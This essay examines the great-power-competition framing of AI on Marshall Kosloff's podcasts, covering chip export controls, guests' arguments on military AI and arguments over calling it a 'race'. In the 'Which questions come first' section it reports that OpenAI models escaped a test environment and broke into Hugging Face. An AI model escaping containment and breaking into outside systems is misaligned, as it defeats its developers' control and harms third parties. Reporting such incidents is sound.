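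The policy on sales to China changed direction twice that year. Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the tighter limits of 2023, so when Kosloff described that trick as over, Nvidia was still using it. In April the government stopped H20 sales by requiring licences, and in July, after lobbying by Nvidia, it said it would grant them. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that this reversal angered national security experts in Washington, even though the administration's AI plan that month had "Winning the Race" on its cover.

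The H200 decision in December went much further. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's formula, the chip scores nearly 16,000, more than three times the 4,800 that had been enough to restrict a chip since 2023. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. The speaker on ChinaTalk replied that "there is no addiction", because leading AI companies already use several kinds of chip and can use AI to rewrite their software for others. If switching is that easy, this also weakens Miller's argument that Nvidia's real advantage is its programming interface.

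Doubts about the controls had spread by 2026. CFR released a podcast episode called *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working*, although the guest may not have shared the view in the title. Sun (2026) argued in *The Incentive Architecture Export Controls Cannot Reach* that tighter controls backfire because they deepen the shortage that drives China's efforts.

Kosloff was right that the United States would keep export controls and that people would have less faith in them, but he didn't foresee how erratic the policy would be. He focused on how smugglers and chip designers could get around the controls, but in 2025 the biggest gap in them came from the administration's own decision to sell.

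## How guests supported or challenged the framing, and what it does to safety questions

Kosloff's guests usually came on to argue a position, and several have argued the same position in books and other interviews. Those sources show what a guest thinks, but not how Kosloff questioned that position or whether it changed his mind.

### Paul Scharre's case for competing

Scharre is a former Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons. He has the most developed version of the competition framing among the guests known to have discussed AI with Kosloff. He compared AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine in a Council on Foreign Relations interview, *Artificial Intelligence and Great Power Competition, With Paul Scharre*, from about the time his book came out. Countries that industrialised early pulled ahead of those that didn't,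 and Scharre expects something similar from AI, though he called this a hypothesis.

He thinks four things decide who leads: data, compute, talent and institutions. He argues that an advantage in data depends on how many users a company has, and rejects the common view that China must win because it has more people and less privacy. Facebook and YouTube each had over 2 billion users worldwide, against 1.2 billion for China's WeChat. Data also transfers badly between uses, so a huge collection of Chinese faces does little to help a system recognise other faces and doesn't help it fly a fighter jet.

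Compute was the clearest American advantage. Scharre supported the limits on chipmaking tools because the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together controlled 90 percent of the market. He had "some concerns about the chip restrictions themselves" but didn't explain them.

He said over half of China's top computer science undergraduates went to the United States for graduate school, and 90 percent of those who earned doctorates there stayed. He wanted better screening for espionage, but thought cutting off this flow would be one of the biggest mistakes Washington could make. In this case, the framing leads to admitting more Chinese scientists rather than shutting China out.

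Institutions are the organisations that put technology to use. Americans invented the aeroplane, but Scharre says this gave them no meaningful advantage by the Second World War. Britain had the same aircraft technology as the United States and Japan but fell behind in carrier aviation because of squabbles inside its military. This emphasis on institutions is close to Kosloff's own interest in state capacity.

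Scharre correctly predicted that chips would stay scarce in China, but he overestimated how much that would hold back its AI. He said that without advanced chips China "simply can't compete in the most advanced AI capability". By mid-2026, however, Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, estimated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute* that the best Chinese models were only five or six months behind. Schneider also estimated that the rest of the world had 10 to 12 times as much compute as China.

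### The danger Scharre sees in speed

Scharre also thinks competition can make both sides less safe. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group, he described a possible "arms race in speed". Armies automate finding and attacking targets, and the faster side gains an edge. The other side then has to match that speed, even if its commanders think the machines make worse decisions. After enough rounds, the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene.

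Scharre compares warfare with stock markets, where trading programs react to one another within milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when that happens, but nobody can halt a war in the same way. He worries about a "flash war" that escalates before anyone understands it. He expects this to take decades, and he says militaries still have choices about how they use the technology. He likes the idea of a speed limit on warfare but doesn't know how it would work.

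The pressure is worse if the machines are unreliable. Scharre told the Council on Foreign Relations about a robot that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had trained on video of Marines walking. The Marines then tried to cross 300 metres and touch the robot without being detected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted the whole way, one hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. Today's systems would probably recognise a moving box, but an enemy will still look for whatever the designers didn't think of.

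Automation is especially frightening in nuclear warning systems. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov had minutes to judge a computer's report of five incoming American missiles. He decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five. Scharre argues that an automated system would have done whatever it was programmed to do. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, objected that a modern language model might know the stakes and reason much as Petrov did. That's a fair objection to his example, but a government would have to be very sure of the model before relying on it.

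Scharre wants the United States to lead in AI, and he also describes how trying to lead could push both countries to drop safeguards they would rather keep. In *Reimagining Democracy's Defense*, Siddarth (2023) thought his book was better on competition between the two countries than on what democracies should do about AI at home. She noted that he avoids the term "arms race" while arguing for a race. She wanted more on the few companies that control the most advanced models, on workers, and on how the public gets a say.

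### Taiwan and the defence companies

Dmitri Alperovitch's argument is more about war than AI. He believes Xi Jinping is preparing to invade Taiwan this decade, and according to the description of his episode of The Realignment, he drew lessons from Vladimir Putin's preparations for invading Ukraine. He also appeared on Kosloff's other podcast. In its description of that episode, Hudson Institute listed "the race for artificial intelligence" among the parts of a cold war that America needs to win, and said the two discussed how to keep that war "cold".

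An invasion of Taiwan would cut American AI companies off from most of their chip supply, so someone who cares only about the American lead already has a strong reason to prevent one. But the export controls weaken one of China's reasons to avoid a war, because the less it can buy from Taiwan's factories, the less it loses if they are destroyed. This probably matters much less than Chinese politics, but it is a drawback of the controls that people can easily miss if they only look at the American lead.

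Shyam Sankar of Palantir, the investor Joe Lonsdale and John Brennan of Scale AI came from companies that want the Pentagon to buy more new technology. Scharre gives a good example of the problem they see. A start-up that did early work on using machine learning to identify objects in radar images had to make a compliance officer one of its first hires. It eventually sold itself to General Dynamics, which could afford the paperwork.

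Sankar has since written *Mobilization* with Madeline Hart. The Realignment summarised Hart's March 2026 interview as a case for mobilising industry to deter war and for "embracing 'heretics' in government". The reasoning is that an enemy is less likely to attack a country that can replace its losses quickly. Brennan's episode applied this concern with military strength directly to AI.

Their commercial interest doesn't make these men wrong, and Scharre, who works at a think tank, also complains about how the Pentagon buys. But the others' commercial interest gave them no reason to ask whether the military should wait until a system is more reliable.

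Kosloff's Hudson podcast covered the same themes. In Hudson Institute's *We Need Stingers. And We Need AI. How Do We Do Both?*, the head of the rocket company Ursa Major discussed how industry could develop AI while still making missiles designed in the 1980s. The title of an episode with the software company Govini, listed in Hudson Institute's *Arsenal of Democracy*, described AI-powered military purchasing as "Here, and Needed". Both titles presuppose a need for military AI.

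### Slow software and a trillion-dollar budget

Timothy B. Lee's argument on the show was about jobs, and the episode description doesn't mention China. According to The Realignment, he thought the 2010s had shown the limits of software's ability to "eat" the physical world, a phrase from a 2011 essay by the investor Marc Andreessen. Lee expected AI to run into the same limits, partly because robots would struggle with manual work.

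If Lee is right, a lead of several months in AI models matters less than the competition framing implies, because factories and armies would take years to use the better models. AI has advanced very quickly since he spoke, but many of the most striking advances have been in tasks that need no physical work, such as proving theorems and finding security flaws. His argument is weaker for hacking, where a better model can do damage within hours.

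It could also support a different kind of competition. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), the China scholar Kyle Chan said he expected faster progress in robotics from China, which has the strongest supply chain for robot parts and the most factories in which to try robots out. If the physical world is what slows AI down, those advantages may matter more than having the best model.

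William Hartung and Ben Freeman disputed a more basic assumption, that America should spend so much on its military. According to the description of The Realignment's *The Pentagon's Trillion Dollar War Machine*, Kosloff and his guests "debate and discuss" the budget, the role of money and corruption in foreign policy, and the proper use of American power. These descriptions don't normally use a word as strong as "debate," so Kosloff probably pushed back, but his arguments aren't included.

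The two authors have made their case on several other shows. KALW's *How military spending drives the US into wars* (2025) reports their view that the trillions spent on weapons and war could have transformed American society. They also think the system is bad for the military. In This Is Hell!'s *A Trillion Dollar War Machine Keeps Americans Poor and at War*, they complain that Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and other old contractors use lobbyists and former officials to keep out any innovation they can't profit from.

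A Palantir executive could agree with much of that, but the newer companies want a share of the budget, while Hartung and Freeman want to shrink it. The host of World That Just Might Work says in the introduction to *TRILLION DOLLAR WAR MACHINE* (2026) that the technology industry wants some of the spending and sees AI as its "ticket".

This is a good reason to distrust companies that warn about China while selling weapons, but it doesn't show that their warnings are false. Cutting the Pentagon's budget wouldn't affect most AI development because, as Scharre points out, the technology comes from the commercial sector.

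### The two TikTok episodes

In April 2024 The Realignment devoted one episode to a security claim and another to a civil-liberties objection. In the first, Adam Klein argued that Congress should force ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app. Klein, a former chair of the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, directs the Strauss Center at the University of Texas, and the center's website now lists Kosloff. According to the episode description, Klein and Kosloff also discussed extending to social media the kind of foreign-ownership ban associated with radio and cable television.

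Two days later Kosloff spoke to the journalist Taylor Lorenz, who opposed the bill, and then to Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at TechFreedom, who argued that the bill as written violated the First Amendment. Someone can accept everything Klein says about Beijing and still agree with Barthold, because a law that responds to a real threat can still be unconstitutional. The Supreme Court sided with Klein on that question in January 2025, when it upheld the law.

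Kosloff gave the critics nearly two hours and Klein one, but the two sides never met, so Klein didn't have to answer Barthold directly. Even so, this was much fairer than his treatment of the security argument for AI. The listings show no comparable pair of guests, one who wants to speed up American AI and one who wants to slow it down.

One reason may be that free speech has lawyers, court cases and a constitutional amendment behind it, so a host covering an app ban knows what the objection will be and whom to invite. In early 2024, the case for slowing AI had no backing as familiar, at least to a politics show.

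### Which questions come first

Kosloff has not set out an order of importance for AI questions. What follows is an analysis of the competition framing itself.

Suppose Congress wanted outside experts to test every powerful model before release. People who use the competition framing would first ask how many months this would delay American companies and whether China would do the same. They would ask later, if at all, whether the tests would catch a dangerous model. Export controls and military purchasing get much more attention because both directly affect America's lead, so they tend to ask whether officials are enforcing the controls and whether the Pentagon is adopting AI quickly enough.

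Loss of control fits the great-power framing badly, because an AI system that escapes its developer can do harm whichever country built it. In July 2026 OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone thinking only about rivalry would have wrongly suspected China. Schneider told the Council on Foreign Relations that people at Hugging Face did suspect China at first, and called the FBI. His interviewer, Sebastian Mallaby, added that Hugging Face used a Chinese model to work out what had happened.

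Agreements with China also look bad when judged only by their effect on the lead, because they restrict whoever is ahead. But great-power competition can be understood more broadly. The description of Annie Jacobsen's March 2024 conversation with Kosloff about nuclear war covers the need for enemies to keep talking to avoid a "disastrous miscalculation". R. David Edelman, a former White House official, makes the same argument about AI on the Brookings podcast. He imagines an incident involving a downed plane and an air-defence system that uses some AI, in which neither government can explain what happened. He wants the two countries to hold hard conversations about this now, as Washington did with Moscow for decades.

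Kosloff's known comments on AI are mostly about chips, money and construction. When he told Frazier and colleagues that Washington had treated AI as "this X factor when it comes to great power competition", he was describing other people's thinking. He has also discussed AI regulation on Hidden Forces, though the published description doesn't give his position. The Realignment has shown an interest in regulating technology companies. In spring 2024 it covered the antitrust case against Amazon and a proposal to rebuild the internet around users' ownership of their data. Siddarth's question about a few companies controlling AI would have fitted easily alongside those topics.

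Kosloff's favourite question is whether the government can do what it has announced. According to Schneider, the federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of about $10 million a year. He doubted that it could find dangers that OpenAI had missed, since OpenAI has far more money and a strong incentive to find them. This is a state capacity problem, and someone who cares about beating China could take it as seriously as anyone else.

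### The argument over the word "race"

The people below are part of a wider dispute about calling AI competition a race, and none of them mentions Kosloff. Chan thinks the word "race" "flattens everything". American companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any mental task a person can, while Chinese policy is more concerned with getting AI into factories, hospitals and government offices. If so, the two countries have different goals.

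Edelman said that in America "race" is more a justification that officials use after choosing a policy. The programme's host, Ryan Hass, cited the Trump administration's drive for more energy production and less AI regulation as examples. But Edelman also said that China does have a political and economic imperative centred on a race. He expects the United States to stay ahead at the frontier, and Chan wants it to keep a lead in hacking and cyber defence. Both accept that there is a rivalry but object to treating it as one race.

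Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society takes a similar position in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that the competition is real but warns that an incomplete picture of it could produce worse results than the threat itself. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, he calls the claim that China won't slow down if America does "complete BS".

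The writer Robert Wright has a more radical objection. In *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning, with Robert Wright* (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026), the host says Wright considers the race framing "self-defeating". Wright argues that if two nuclear powers both believe superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would give its owner total dominance, whichever is slightly behind has a strong incentive to attack before the other finishes building it. That incentive exists even if both governments are wrong about how powerful superintelligence would be.

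Wright also thinks some dangers are beyond any one country's control. If AI helps someone make a biological weapon, the disease will spread across borders. Alan Rozenshtein replied that even the most hawkish people would like to cooperate with China if they could, and that the difficulty is making sure the other side doesn't cheat. Wright concedes that checking on AI is harder than checking on nuclear weapons. He proposes friendlier relations in general, because countries that deal with each other a lot know more about what the other is doing. That could help over decades, but it seems too slow for the race he describes, in which a lead of two or three months might be decisive.

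Mallaby made a good case against slowing down alone, telling Schneider that a country should go "slow and safely everywhere or slow and safely nowhere". Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download. If Washington holds back American models but does nothing about these Chinese ones, the threat grows while American defences do not improve.

The same premise can lead to opposite policies. Mallaby wants a deal with China. He says the investor David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, reasons that America shouldn't slow itself because it can't slow China.

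A lot depends on how much safety rules would shrink the US lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the effect is "so small that even the sign is uncertain". That looks right if the lead is measured in compute. Going by Schneider's lower figure, a rule that used up 5 percent of the compute outside China would cut a tenfold advantage to 9.5-fold. It looks less obvious if the lead is measured in months, since a two-month delay for testing would use up at least a third of a five- or six-month lead. But that applies only to released models, because a company can keep working on its next model while testers examine the last.

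Schneider disagreed with Mallaby and thought even a one-sided American lead was useful for safety. He argued that better models can find and fix security flaws before Chinese models are good enough to exploit them, and that Chinese hackers have far fewer chips to run their models on. He also expected Beijing to change its mind once one of its own models does something alarming, much as it came to take climate change seriously in the 2010s. Mallaby replied that defenders can patch software but can't protect people in a shopping mall from an engineered virus the same way, and Schneider said he didn't have a good answer to that.
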